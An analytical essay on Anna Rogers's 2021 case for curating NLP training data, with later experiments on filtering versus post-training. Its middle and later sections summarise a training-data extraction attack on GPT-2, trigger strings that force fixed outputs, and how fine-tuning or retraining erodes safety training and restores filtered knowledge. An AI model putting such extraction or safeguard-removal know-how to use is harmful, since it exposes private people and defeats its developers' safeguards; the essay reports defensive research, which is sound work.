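# Anna Rogers on training data: the case for curation and the checklist for responsible data use

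## The 2021 dispute over training data

Anna Rogers is an associate professor at the IT University of Copenhagen who works on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language. In 2021 she published two position papers on the text that NLP systems learn from: *Changing the World by Changing the Data*, which she wrote alone, and *'Just What do You Think You're Doing, Dave?'*, which she wrote with Timothy Baldwin and Kobi Leins. Both came out of a debate in the field at the time over whether developers should choose that text more carefully or just gather more of it.

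### Building a language model in 2021

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to stretches of text. The usual kind works through a text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. For each token it estimates a probability given everything that came before, and the product of these estimates is the probability of the whole text:

Pr(x₁, …, xₙ) = Pr(x₁) × Pr(x₂ | x₁) × … × Pr(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

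Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, so that it assigns a higher probability to real text. (Formally, training minimises the negative logarithm of that product.) Some models, such as Google's BERT, are instead trained to predict a hidden word from the words on both sides of it. Either way, the correct answers are already in the text, so nobody has to label anything and developers could use as much text as they could get.

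This first stage is called pretraining. In the second stage, fine-tuning, developers trained the same model further on a smaller set of labelled examples for one task, such as tweets marked as abusive or harmless, or questions paired with answers. BERT made this two-stage approach popular.

Most of the pretraining text came from the web, and the amount grew every year. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) lists 16 gigabytes of training data for BERT in 2019, 570 for OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 and 745 for Google's Switch-C in 2021. Over the same period, parameter counts rose from 340 million to 1.57 trillion. Test results rose too. Rogers notes that in December 2020 models twice passed the human score on SuperGLUE, a set of eight tests of language understanding.

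### What the models had picked up

Rogers's position paper starts from a series of studies suggesting that such scores overstated the models' abilities. Many of these studies concern annotation artifacts, accidental patterns in labelled data that let a model get the right answer without doing the intended task. Her most vivid example is the word "football".

At most about 3% of tweets are abusive, so a random sample contains too few to be much use. The creators of one dataset for detecting abuse on Twitter therefore searched for words likely to appear near abuse. The search brought in many tweets about women as football commentators, and a lot of those were sexist. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, trained a simple text classifier on the dataset and ran it on 500 random tweets that mentioned football or sport. The classifier labelled 70% of them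 abusive, but when the researchers read the tweets, they put the true share at 5% or less. The classifier had scored 80.5 out of 100 on tweets from its own dataset using F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, but it scored between 53 and 62 on five other abuse datasets. It could also use authorship as a shortcut, since a single account had written 99% of the racist tweets.

Rogers summarizes the case as a model concluding that sports fans are violent, which is not quite what happened. The case also involved labelled data and a classifier far simpler than BERT. More importantly, the fault came from a deliberate choice of search words. The example therefore supports choosing data carefully, but it also shows that choosing data is not enough.

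Pretraining text also passed social biases on to the models. Bender and colleagues cite Hutchinson and others, who found that BERT linked phrases about disabled people with more negative words, and that texts about mental illness often discussed gun violence, homelessness and drug addiction. Gehman and others showed that models like GPT-3 could produce toxic text from a harmless prompt. They also found 272,000 documents from unreliable news sites and 63,000 from banned Reddit forums in the training data of GPT-2, OpenAI's earlier model. The size of these effects is hard to measure because automatic toxicity scorers are also biased. One widely used scorer gave higher toxicity scores to sentences that merely named a marginalised group.

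Memorisation was more surprising, because researchers had assumed that a model leaks its training text only when it overfits, meaning that it does much better on that text than on new text. GPT-2 barely overfitted, but in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) showed that it still leaked training text. They generated a large body of text with GPT-2, ranked the samples by how probable they were under GPT-2 relative to a reference such as a second model, and selected 1,800 candidates, which OpenAI helped to check against the training data. More than 600 were word-for-word copies, and 16 contained contact details of private individuals. One gave a person's full name, address, email, phone and fax numbers, which appeared on only a few web pages.

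The paper calls a string *k*-eidetic memorised if some prompt makes the model produce it and it occurs in at most *k* training documents. A smaller *k* is more worrying. Some of the strings had a *k* of 1, though training went over each page about 12 times. The details were also already public, but the person who had posted them as the contact for a software project had not agreed to have a text generator give them out in response to unrelated prompts. Larger models leaked more than smaller ones. The subject was still open in 2025, when *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information in Language Model* tracked how models memorise email addresses that occur exactly once in their training text.

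Rare grammar was the opposite problem, because the models should have learned it but were slow to do so. In *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?*, Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues (2020) compared versions of one model, RoBERTa, pretrained on between 1 million and about 30 billion words. Their grammar test uses pairs of sentences that differ by one edit. The model passes if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. The models learned irregular word forms such as "broke" from relatively little data, but needed more to learn island effects, which are limits on where a question word can come from. These limits are why "What did you hear that Ann bought?" is good English and "What did you hear the rumour that Ann bought?" is not.

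| Accuracy (%) | 1M words | 10M | 100M | 1B | 30B | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular forms | 78–79 | 84–91 | 90–94 | 93–95 | 96.2 | 97.0 |
| Island effects | 49–51 | 47–54 | 61–63 | 63–70 | 80.7 | 84.9 |
| Quantifiers | 65–67 | 59–63 | 61–65 | 62–71 | 69.8 | 86.6 |

Rogers reports that the model needed under 10 million training tokens to learn irregular verbs and that it "struggled with island effects even after 30B tokens". The second claim is stronger than the data support. At 30 billion words (Zhang and colleagues count words, not tokens), the model was about four points short of human accuracy on islands, but it never properly learned quantifiers, expressions like "more than two" and "at least two". The general finding of Zhang and colleagues also runs counter to hers, because the model had learned most of the grammar they tested after 100 million words. It needed billions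 of words to learn common sense and the harder tasks that seem to depend on it.

Rogers also worries about security, because an attacker could force a model to give a fixed answer by adding certain strings of words to an input.

### The quarrel over "Stochastic Parrots"

By the time Rogers wrote, training data had become a contentious subject, mainly because of *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. Its lead authors were the linguist Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru, who worked on AI ethics at Google. The title is their metaphor for a language model, a system that stitches together bits of language by probability, without reference to meaning. The paper made the news before it was published, when Gebru left Google in December 2020 in a conflict over it. Accounts differed on whether she had resigned or the company had dismissed her.

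Much of the paper by Bender and colleagues is about energy use and about readers who mistake fluent text for thought, but it also gives fairly concrete advice on data. Developers should budget for documentation when they plan a dataset, and collect only as much text as that budget lets them document. Otherwise they build up what the paper calls documentation debt, where a dataset is undocumented and too big to document afterwards. Bender and colleagues also wanted developers to choose what to include, rather than scrape everything and filter it later. Filtering can also do harm. One large web dataset dropped every page that contained any of about 400 "bad" words, most of them to do with sex, and they thought this was bound to reduce the number of pages that LGBTQ people had written for each other.

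Critics called the paper political. Michael Lissack, a philosopher of science who states that he is not a computer scientist, makes this complaint most fully, working from a preprint circulating that December. In *The Slodderwetenschap (Sloppy Science) of Stochastic Parrots*, Lissack (2021) grants that the paper raises real questions about what large models are for, but calls it advocacy presented as research. He argues that it lists harms, omits benefits, and rests on twelve unstated premises, including that curation can prevent bias and that there are people wise enough to do the curating. He also fears censorship, and asks what would stop a curated model from policing the words that scientists use.

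Some of Lissack's criticisms are mistaken. Bender and colleagues write "we advocate" in the published version, and they do discuss a benefit, better automatic captions for deaf people. They also did not propose that a model should police anyone's speech. Lissack is more persuasive when he objects to the paper's balance, since it covers harms at far greater length than benefits, and when he asks who gets to choose.

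Rogers replies briefly that papers advocate research agendas all the time, quoting the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, and that a whole subfield works on reducing bias in models without drawing the same anger. This addresses the word "advocacy" but not the missing benefits. Later in her paper she largely concedes that point, writing that if one side talks mostly about benefits and the other mostly about harms, the two become adversaries, and she asks for proper cost-benefit analysis. The NLP researcher Yoav Goldberg objected for a different reason, that some uses call for a model of language as people actually use it.

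### GPT-2 and the convenience sample

Both of Rogers's papers use GPT-2 as an example of an unexamined choice of data. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues trained it on WebText, a collection of millions of web pages. They wanted pages "curated/filtered by humans", but paying people to filter the web would have cost too much, so they relied on votes that Reddit users had already cast. They took every link from Reddit to an outside page that had earned at least 3 karma, roughly a net score of three upvotes. This gave them 45 million links and, after cleaning, slightly over 8 million documents, according to the extracts in service-science.info's *Annotated Bibliography Item*.

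WebText is a convenience sample, meaning data gathered because it was easy to get rather than because it represents a chosen population. The makers of the British National Corpus, by contrast, set out to cover many kinds of British speech and writing and recorded what they had included. WebText's pages were chosen by whoever happened to vote on Reddit. A 2016 survey that Bender and colleagues cite found that 67% of Reddit's American users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. Rogers and colleagues write of "predominantly young white men", but the figures Bender and colleagues give cover only sex and age. These users mostly did not write the pages they picked, so WebText tells us more about what they liked to read than about how they talk. Their choices also influenced GPT-3, because OpenAI filtered a much larger crawl of the web by keeping the documents that most resembled GPT-2's training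 data.

Rogers objects to convenience samples only when researchers use them without saying so. As a remedy, she favours the data statement, which Bender and Batya Friedman proposed in 2018. It is a written description of whose language a dataset contains and whom it is meant to represent. For WebText, it might record the karma rule, what surveys show about Reddit's users, and the fact that nobody knows who wrote most of the pages.

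### Two papers and an ethics review

*Changing the World by Changing the Data* sets out the arguments for and against curating data and concludes in favor of it. Rogers argues that developers already choose what goes into their data, and that the only open question is how carefully they do it. The paper is addressed to her own field, NLP, and ends with proposals for how the field should teach, review and reward work on data.

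The checklist paper has a more practical origin. In 2021 NAACL, the conference of the North American chapter of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), ran its first ethics review, co-chaired by Bender. Another ACL conference, EMNLP, had tried one in 2020, but its ethics chairs came in only after the ordinary reviewing was over, according to ACL's *Ethics Committee Chairs Metadata at CL/NLP Conferences*. The ethics chairs' report for NAACL (2021) records that reviewers flagged 143 of 1,797 main-track submissions. The program chairs accepted seven papers on conditions, which six of them met.

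Although few, these papers caused much disagreement. Hakkani-Tur, Zettlemoyer and Rumshisky (2021), in *Takeaways @ NAACL 2021*, describe disputes in which authors and ethics reviewers cited different clauses of the same website's terms of service. In other cases the committee objected to how a study had used data or paid its annotators, even though the authors' own ethics review board had approved the research. The three program chairs concluded that those boards and university lawyers should settle such questions before a study begins. The ethics chairs disagreed, arguing that even after a review board allows a study, a conference still has to decide whether to publish it.

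Rogers, Baldwin and Leins take the "many disagreements" that followed this review as a sign that the field had no common standard for using data responsibly. Their paper covers the legal and ethical principles that apply to collecting text, shows where these conflict, and offers a draft checklist for NLP conferences to adopt or adapt.

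## Rogers's case that curation is unavoidable, and the objections to it

In a footnote near the start of her paper, Rogers defines data curation as making choices about what to include in a language resource. The choices can concern what people say (football commentary, for instance), how they say it (with or without swearing), or who is speaking and to whom. The definition covers pretraining text as well as labelled data, and a choice counts even if nobody gave it any thought. Her central argument depends on this breadth. It runs roughly as follows:

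1. Every corpus is a sample of some people's language. People differ in the grammar they favour, the subjects they talk about and what they leave unsaid, so there is no "language in general" to collect. Even a corpus of British English would misrepresent the country if all of it came from London.
2. Such a sample carries a picture of the world, whether or not anyone intended it to. Linguists study a group's outlook by collecting its speech, and a training corpus is a collection of the same kind, usually without a record of whose speech it is.
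3. A model trained on the sample makes predictions that fit this picture. If the sources are mixed and undocumented, the result is still not neutral. It is a blend of signals that nobody has described.
4. People learn language from what they hear and read, and some of that now comes from models.
5. Any mismatch between the language of a widely used system and the language of its users will therefore have some effect on the world. This is as true of a convenience sample as of a carefully designed one.

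Rogers describes three ways the effect in step 5 could come about. Generated text adds to what people read, and she cites a figure of 4.5 billion words a day from GPT-3 alone in 2021. Systems that interpret speech or writing encourage people to use the kinds of language those systems can handle. Systems that grade essays or process applications affect people's lives directly, and they also work better with some kinds of language than others. Her evidence that people pick up patterns from their surroundings is solid, but it comes from research on how humans learn from other humans. She had no measurements of how generated text affects its readers, and she says only that the impact of popular commercial systems "may be significant".

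### What the definition settles

The argument does show that nobody can opt out of curation as Rogers defines it. Even a developer who downloads a crawl of the public web has chosen web pages over phone calls, private messages and most of what people say aloud. But this conclusion follows from her definition, which already counts every choice as curation. Bender and colleagues contrasted curation with "ingesting everything on the web", whereas Rogers's definition covers both. Her argument therefore doesn't show that curation in the disputed sense is unavoidable. *Data, Data Everywhere* (2024), a guide to building pretraining datasets, uses a narrower definition than Rogers's (identifying, organising, storing and cleaning datasets), and a developer can skip much of that work.

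To get from "choices are inevitable" to "choose more carefully", Rogers must also show that careful choices produce better models than careless ones, and by enough to justify the effort. None of the five steps shows this. Someone could accept them all and still think that extra care changes little, or even makes things worse. A reader commenting on Goldberg's critique in October 2021 made roughly this objection, warning that hand-picking data can replace random bias with the researcher's own. The reader added that social scientists have curated by hand for decades and have still done serious harm.

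Rogers supports the missing premise with the failures that open her paper, such as the abuse classifier that reacted to the word "football". These failures show that poor data causes trouble, which is some reason to expect better data to help, but they do not show how much it would help. She concludes modestly that "we might as well at least try".

The argument does succeed in showing that developers need to justify using an uncontrolled sample. If no corpus is neutral, a developer cannot defend a web crawl by saying that nobody interfered with it. Rogers asks anyone who uses such a sample to argue either that its biases can safely be ignored or that the benefits outweigh the risks. That demand seems fair, and it does not depend on how one defines curation.

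### Should a model mirror its data?

Rogers lists six objections. She accepts two as valid, those about describing language as it is and about whose values to use. She leaves two more, about algorithmic fixes and hand-design, for experiments to settle. She flatly rejects only the claims that training sets are already complete and that an imperfect dataset is not worth improving.

In *A criticism of Stochastic Parrots*, Goldberg (2021) makes the case for describing language as it is. He agrees with most of what Bender and colleagues wrote, but objects that they treat as settled the political question of whether a model should reflect its data or the world as its makers think it should be. He points out that slurs are part of language and that a model that has never seen one cannot recognise it, so a toxicity filter built on such a model would let very toxic text through. Historians may want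 a model of old texts with all the prejudices left in, and novelists use foul language deliberately. If an application should not produce such language, Goldberg would rather deal with it in the application, case by case. He also asks who gets to decide what counts as a slur.

Rogers calls this "a completely valid argument". Nobody should clean up a corpus meant for studying prejudice, and GPT-2's training text is a reasonable sample for modelling the outlook of Reddit users. She objects to treating GPT-2 as a general-purpose model. She adds that most NLP research builds systems for practical tasks, which the natural mix of language may not suit. People's everyday questions are mostly about the time and the weather, so a faithful sample of them would make a poor training set for a question-answering system. A researcher who does want a faithful sample has to do more work on the data, to check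 whether the corpus represents what it should.

Rogers and Goldberg disagree less than their exchange suggests. Answering a reader in April 2021, Goldberg said he had never thought that web text represented the world. "The data is reflective of the data", he wrote, so text from Reddit shows how people write on Reddit. He also granted that models probably don't reflect even that accurately, since they tend to over-represent common events and under-represent rare ones. This weakens both arguments. Leaving the data alone does not give Goldberg a model that reflects it accurately, and the link Rogers draws in her third step between a corpus and its model is looser than she suggests.

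They still differ over where to intervene. Goldberg says it depends on the use. That answer works well for a historian training a model on one archive, but it is less helpful to the developer of a general model whose uses nobody can list in advance.

An anonymous reviewer of Rogers's paper gave another reason not to curate the data: training sets are now so large that "they are the entire data universe" rather than a sample. Rogers replies that this universe would have to be everything people say and write. Nobody has collected that, and she hopes nobody will, for practical, ethical and legal reasons. The data developers do collect is skewed because people have unequal access to technology and unequal power to protect their privacy and copyright, and because platforms like Facebook keep huge volumes of speech to themselves.

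She is right, and simple arithmetic shows why size does not help. Suppose a group makes up a share *p* of all speakers, everyone produces equal amounts of language, and the group's words reach the corpus at *r* times the rate of everyone else's. Its share of the corpus is then

*pr* / (*pr* + 1 − *p*)

The formula does not include the size of the corpus, so a group with 10% of the speakers and a quarter of the usual rate accounts for about 2.7% of the text whether the corpus has a million words or a trillion.

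The reviewer could have made the better argument that 2.7% of a trillion words is still a great deal to learn from. The commenter who warned about researchers' bias also noted that small datasets can miss small groups altogether. The German Credit Dataset, a standard resource in fairness research, has only 1,000 entries, too few to reveal the problems of Germany's 60,000 Sorbs, a Slavic minority.

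### Changing the model instead

The strongest objection to careful selection is that, although data shape models, developers can deal with the results later. According to Rogers, Goldberg and the machine-learning researcher Jacob Buckman both suggest keeping the hate speech and using it to teach a system what to block. A model trained without bad examples would be worse at this, for the reason Goldberg gives about slurs.

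*Filtering vs finetuning* (2021), a blog post by someone whose job included fine-tuning, makes the fullest case for fine-tuning over filtering. It argues that even if developers remove racist documents from the pretraining text, a user can still ask for an essay defending a racist thesis, and a model that generalises well may write one. The post therefore proposes treating pretraining as learning knowledge and fine-tuning as learning behaviour, so that the model knows about racism and learns to argue against it. It predicts that as models improve, filtering will work less well and fine-tuning better. The post acknowledges that fine-tuning requires good data, probably from people, and hard decisions about how the model should behave. It also grants that pretraining data "clearly needs improvement".

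Rogers says that which approach will work better is an empirical question, and she expects the two to complement each other. More interestingly, she argues that algorithmic fixes need much of the same work on data. To find out whether a system blocks hate speech, somebody has to define hate speech, build a test set and make sure it does not overlap with the training text. She could have added that choosing the examples for fine-tuning is itself curation by her definition. The dispute with *Filtering vs finetuning* is then about the stage at which to choose data, which her general argument cannot settle.

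Another objection is that deep learning was supposed to end this sort of labour. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, Pereira and his Google colleagues Alon Halevy and Peter Norvig (2009) urged researchers to stop seeking "extremely elegant theories" and rely on data. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) draws a harsher conclusion from 70 years of AI research, arguing that building human knowledge into a system helps at first, but that progress then stalls and general methods that exploit ever cheaper computing overtake it. Rogers says bluntly that her own proposal requires more work than early AI research did, because those researchers only had to define a phenomenon, while a data curator must also find hundreds of examples of it.

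She replies that chess and Go, which computers mastered without expert knowledge, are closed worlds with known rules, whereas language comes from the social world and affects it. This answers only half of Sutton's examples. The others, speech recognition and computer vision, are not closed worlds, and in speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. Rogers also relies on the claim that deep-learning systems are "still brittle" outside the cases their training data cover well, which was much truer of models in 2021 than in 2026.

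A stronger reply is that Sutton objects to building knowledge into the method, and says almost nothing about which data a method should learn from. Developers have since automated much of that choice. *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection* (2025) lists deduplication, the removal of personal information, toxicity filtering and quality filtering among the established approaches, and itself uses a model to select structured, knowledge-rich documents. No team could select data on this scale by hand, and automating the work is fairly close to what Sutton recommends. People still have a decision to make, however, because according to *Data, Data Everywhere*, selection methods typically keep the documents that most resemble a source somebody has already judged to be good.

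### Perfection and values

A perfect training set would give a strong signal for every linguistic phenomenon, but most words and constructions are rare. Under Zipf's law, an item's frequency is roughly proportional to 1 divided by its rank, so the thousandth most common word appears about a thousandth as often as the most common one. Critics conclude that curation can never produce a perfect training set. Rogers agrees that perhaps nobody will ever build one, but replies that an imperfect dataset can still be better than the last. Her example of an improvement is a sentiment classifier that matches current accuracy, handles negation and does not assume that football fans are violent. This is her easiest reply, since the objection would apply equally to most engineering, but it does not address how much work each improvement would take.

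The objection about values is harder to answer. Choosing data means deciding which values and which people a model will represent, and neither linguistics nor social science has an agreed answer. Even the categories differ between countries. Rogers gives the example of discrimination by skin tone, which stands for race in the United States and for ethnicity, caste and class in India.

She calls the objection "entirely valid", but says that it applies to imposing one set of choices on everyone, not to curation itself. Some researchers will use convenience samples, and others will build a corpus that represents a world without racial prejudice. She accepts both, provided the researchers document whom the data represent and for what purpose. For commercial systems, she imagines developers announcing their policies and revising them as users' preferences change, and companies competing to serve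 particular communities well.

This is persuasive for research datasets, because there can be many of them and researchers can choose among them. It is less persuasive for a general model that a company sells worldwide. Users can learn from documentation whose values went into the model, but that doesn't give them a different model to use. Rogers sees the danger in commercial systems whose data choices are hidden. Publishing those choices would be an improvement, but someone would still have made them for everyone else.

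### Why the field neglected data

Rogers argues that researchers were not thinking more about data because their incentives discouraged it. Building models brings prestige, while work on data has a reputation as "janitorial" and pays less. Engineers who must produce a paper every two months have no time to study their data, and few have the training. Students take a one-semester course that uses only existing datasets, and learn that they can use a grammatical parser without knowing any syntax.

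Peer review makes the problem worse. Rogers and Augenstein (2020), in *What Can We Do to Improve Peer Review in NLP?*, had already argued that conferences give reviewers a poorly defined task and force them to compare very different kinds of papers. A reviewer who expects a new model may mark down a paper just because it presents a dataset instead. An ACL 2019 reviewer complained that one paper was "mostly a description of the corpus and its collection".

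Rogers proposes five steps. The first is for the camps to understand each other better: ethicists are not out to "cancel" everybody, linguists can spot a tokenizer that mishandles suffixes, and engineers mostly need time and collaborators. The second, and most concrete, is to change the incentives. She wants conferences to consider the type of contribution when they assign reviewers and design review forms, always offer a track for datasets, and give that track its own best-paper awards. The third is to teach basic linguistics and some psychology in NLP courses. The fourth is to collaborate, ideally from the moment a team starts selecting its data, and she suggests a skills exchange to help students at less well-connected universities find partners.

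The last step is to estimate a system's costs and benefits before releasing it. Developers would ask who will encounter it, who might benefit, who might be harmed (including people who never use it), whether anyone harmed could be compensated, how much energy it needs and what a malicious user could do with it. Rogers wants economists and lawyers to help develop templates and calculators for such questions. She admits that each question involves so much uncertainty that "it is not clear how to even start", and she offers no way to weigh harms against benefits.

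### Did reviewers mark down new data?

Rogers's claim about reviewing is one of the few here that can be checked against figures. *Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, 2023) analysed 10,405 submissions to four conferences held in 2020 and 2021. Submitters had filled in a reproducibility form, which is separate from the checklist for responsible data use. In one item, they stated whether their paper described how they had collected any new data. Those with no new data were supposed to answer "not applicable", so Magnusson and colleagues took every "yes" or "no" as a sign of new data. By that measure, 44.5% of submissions had some.

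The conferences accepted 39.4% of these submissions overall. The acceptance rate for papers with new data was 5.1 percentage points lower than for the rest. Reviewers at the two conferences with available scores also judged papers with new data slightly harder to reproduce, even when the authors said they had described the collection process.

The gap is what Rogers would predict, but it is weak evidence of prejudice. The measure is indirect, since some authors answered "no" when they meant "not applicable". It also covers far more than dataset papers, because a paper about a new model counts if its authors collected a small test set. Some reviewers may also have had good reasons, since 14.1% of the submissions with new data did not describe how the authors had collected it, and 28.9% did not offer the data for download. Magnusson and colleagues cite Rogers on the low prestige of data work,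 but leave open whether the gap causes that low prestige or results from it.

Rogers tried her own remedy as a program chair of ACL's 2023 conference. She and her co-chairs asked authors to state their type of contribution and tried to assign reviewers who were interested in that type, which they managed for about 85% of reviews. In *Program Chairs' Report on Peer Review at ACL 2023*, Rogers, Karpinska and colleagues (2023) give an acceptance rate of 49.25% for papers that contributed a data resource and 46.37% for the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. Resource papers also had a slight advantage outside the track for datasets, where reviewers might have been expected to be less sympathetic.

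In these figures, dataset papers were at no visible disadvantage at a large conference two years after Rogers wrote. The figures do not show that the matching closed a gap, because there was no comparison group without it, and because authors labelled their own papers in 2023, whereas Magnusson and colleagues had to infer which ones had new data. Rogers's advice has also reached the reviewer instructions of ACL Rolling Review, the shared reviewing system for ACL conferences. They now list resources among the field's legitimate contributions and use the 2019 complaint about the corpus paper as an example of what reviewers should avoid.

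## Later evidence on choosing training data

Rogers left it to experiments to settle whether selecting training text works better than correcting the model afterwards. A fair test requires training the same model from scratch on different versions of the data, which several groups have now done. Their results show what models learn from different text, but do not cover the last step of Rogers's argument, in which generated text changes how people write and speak.

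### Removing bad text or correcting the model later

The best evidence for correcting the model later comes from *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), in which Li, Chen and colleagues deliberately added bad text to the training data. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on 20 to 26 billion tokens. Every version received the same amount of text from C4, a web dataset already filtered for offensive content. Some also received posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, in proportions from 5% to 25%. They then gave each model 3,000 prompts from each of two collections, ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts, and an automatic scorer rated the toxicity of its responses.

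Immediately after pretraining, the 4chan models were more toxic, as expected, but they responded much better to correction. Li and colleagues tried several methods, including a polite instruction in the prompt, direct preference optimisation (DPO) and steering. DPO is a form of post-training, which adjusts a pretrained model's behaviour, and it teaches the model to prefer some answers to others. Steering finds the direction in a model's internal activity that tracks toxicity and pushes the activity the other way while the model is writing.

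| Toxicity score (0–100) | ToxiGen, clean data | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, clean data | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Instruction in prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |

The strong-steering row slightly overstates the 4chan model's advantage, because steering also makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text, and this effect was larger for the 4chan model than for the clean one. DPO gives a fairer comparison because it worsened both models' predictions by about the same amount, and the 4chan model was still far less toxic. After ordinary fine-tuning on good examples, the 4chan model was only slightly less toxic than the clean one. With steering, the benefit was largest when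 4chan text made up about 10% of the training data, and it shrank at higher percentages.

Li and colleagues explain this by how a network stores concepts. It has more of them than it has dimensions to put them in, so concepts have to share. If each concept *i* has a direction *v*ᵢ of length 1, its entanglement is its largest overlap with any other concept:

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all j ≠ i

When concepts are highly entangled, suppressing one disturbs others. In a toy network with 12 features and 4 dimensions, a rare feature became less entangled as the researchers added more examples of it. The Olmo models fit this account, since simple classifiers applied to their internal activity detected toxic text slightly better after the models were trained on 4chan. Goldberg's point about slurs relies on a similar idea.

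In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found the opposite for documents related to biological threats. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without these documents. Their strongest filter simply dropped any document containing two or more terms from a list, which removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents. A gentler version used a small classifier to keep harmless documents that the list had flagged in the last stage of the data, and even this version took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

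The filtered models did no better than chance on questions about the removed subject when they could not compare a list of possible answers, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall. O'Brien and colleagues then retrained the models on relevant text to see how quickly they regained the knowledge. They still had little of it after 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much training as the best post-training safeguards could withstand. Even training on Wikipedia articles alone quickly broke one of those safeguards, but it had no effect on the filtered models.

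Filtering did not stop a model from using the information when it was supplied in the prompt, for example by a search tool. The tests also relied on multiple-choice questions about related but harmless biology, and the models were weaker than others of their size.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the two results differ because of what is being filtered. Scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of documents, so a model that isn't trained on them can't work it out from the rest. Toxicity and a willingness to go along with harmful requests don't depend on particular facts, and a model can pick them up from almost any text. Filtering should therefore work for scientific knowledge and do much less for these tendencies. They call this explanation speculation, which is reasonable because the two experiments also differ in model size and filter.

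Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, provide some support for the second half. They scored web pages for danger from 0 to 5 and trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different selections. After safety training, all the models refused nearly every harmful request. They differed only after further fine-tuning on school maths problems, which weakens safety training. A model pretrained on unfiltered text then complied with 38.8% of harmful requests, while one pretrained only on the safest pages complied with 43.8%.

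Rewriting the bad pages reduced compliance. For example, another language model turned a page showing a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, into a conversation in which a child asks a parent about the picture. Adding rewritten pages of this kind lowered compliance to 33.6%. The researchers turned the most dangerous pages into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request, which lowered it to 25.1%, and essays on why the requests were wrong lowered it to 20.0%.

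These figures don't fully support either side. Removal alone backfired, as critics of filtering could have predicted. But *Filtering vs finetuning* argued for leaving behaviour to fine-tuning, and here good behaviour lasted longer when it was taught in pretraining. Rewriting web pages into moral lessons is also a very thorough way of choosing data.

A remaining worry about filtering is that a model with no knowledge of a subject might fail to refuse questions about it when it should. Rathi and Radford (2026) tested this in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They removed individual tokens instead of whole documents because models can learn from fragments, as GPT-2 did when it learned some French from phrases quoted in English pages.

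Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, fell to about chance on two medical exams but kept its scores in other sciences, apart from a slight loss in biology. After being trained to refuse medical questions, it refused them twice as often as an unfiltered model and refused ordinary requests no more often. A model whose training data had whole documents removed learned to refuse medical questions poorly, and it refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

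Rathi and Radford think refusal is easy to teach here because the model only has to distinguish words it was trained on from words it wasn't. This doesn't work for toxicity, because the words in toxic sentences also occur in innocent ones. Their filtered models were also poor at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer could not easily allow one and block the other.

Their results for document filtering are less encouraging than those of O'Brien and colleagues. Restoring the lost knowledge took 13 times as much retraining after token removal as after a leading method of making a trained model forget, but only 1.5 times as much after document filtering. The two teams used different comparison methods and different criteria for when the knowledge had been restored, so the figures don't contradict each other, but the tenfold advantage reported in *Deep Ignorance* may not hold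 in every comparison.

The evidence so far favours filtering when the material to be removed concerns a well-defined subject. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly describes filtering as effective against "some undesired capabilities". The difficulties it lists include the many languages of the web, cultural bias in deciding what to moderate, and the fact that the harm in a text often depends on context.

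### Whose mentions the filters remove

Bender and colleagues warned in 2021 that filters can silence the people they are supposed to protect. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) measured something close to this in *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Christian Hardmeier works at the same university as Rogers.) They read 55 technical reports on English language models to see which filters developers use, then ran seven of them on five samples of about 100,000 documents each from a 2024 web crawl. They searched the samples for names of people, matched these to a database built from Wikidata, and counted how many mentions each filter removed. They grouped people by gender and by whether they were Western or "post-colonial", the paper's term for a group that includes minorities such as African Americans.

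| Share of mentions removed (%) | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list used for C4 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| Hatebase word list | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| FastText toxicity classifier | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1 | 17.2 | 12.7 | 11.2 |
| Similarity to WebText | 44.6 | 42.6 | 33.1 | 33.4 |

Filters for harmful text removed mentions of women at higher rates than mentions of men. The C4 word list mostly caught pornographic terms. The Western women that it and similar filters removed were most often pornographic actors, although that was not among the most common occupations of Western women in the samples. Some removals are harder to defend. "Married to" was among the five most common matches for the Hatebase list, which is meant to find hate speech.

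Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that these filters systematically make women less visible in training data. The filters clearly reduce women's share of the mentions, but only slightly. By the figures in the table, the C4 list would lower it from 21.5% to about 21.2%, so the imbalance already present on the web matters far more than the filtering.

The last two filters, of the kind OpenAI used for GPT-3, have a much larger effect in the other direction, removing mentions of men at higher rates. With the WebText filter, women's share would rise to nearly 25%. But these filters are poor at removing harmful text. The WebText filter removed 45% of all sentences and still kept 69% of those that the other filters had marked as harmful.

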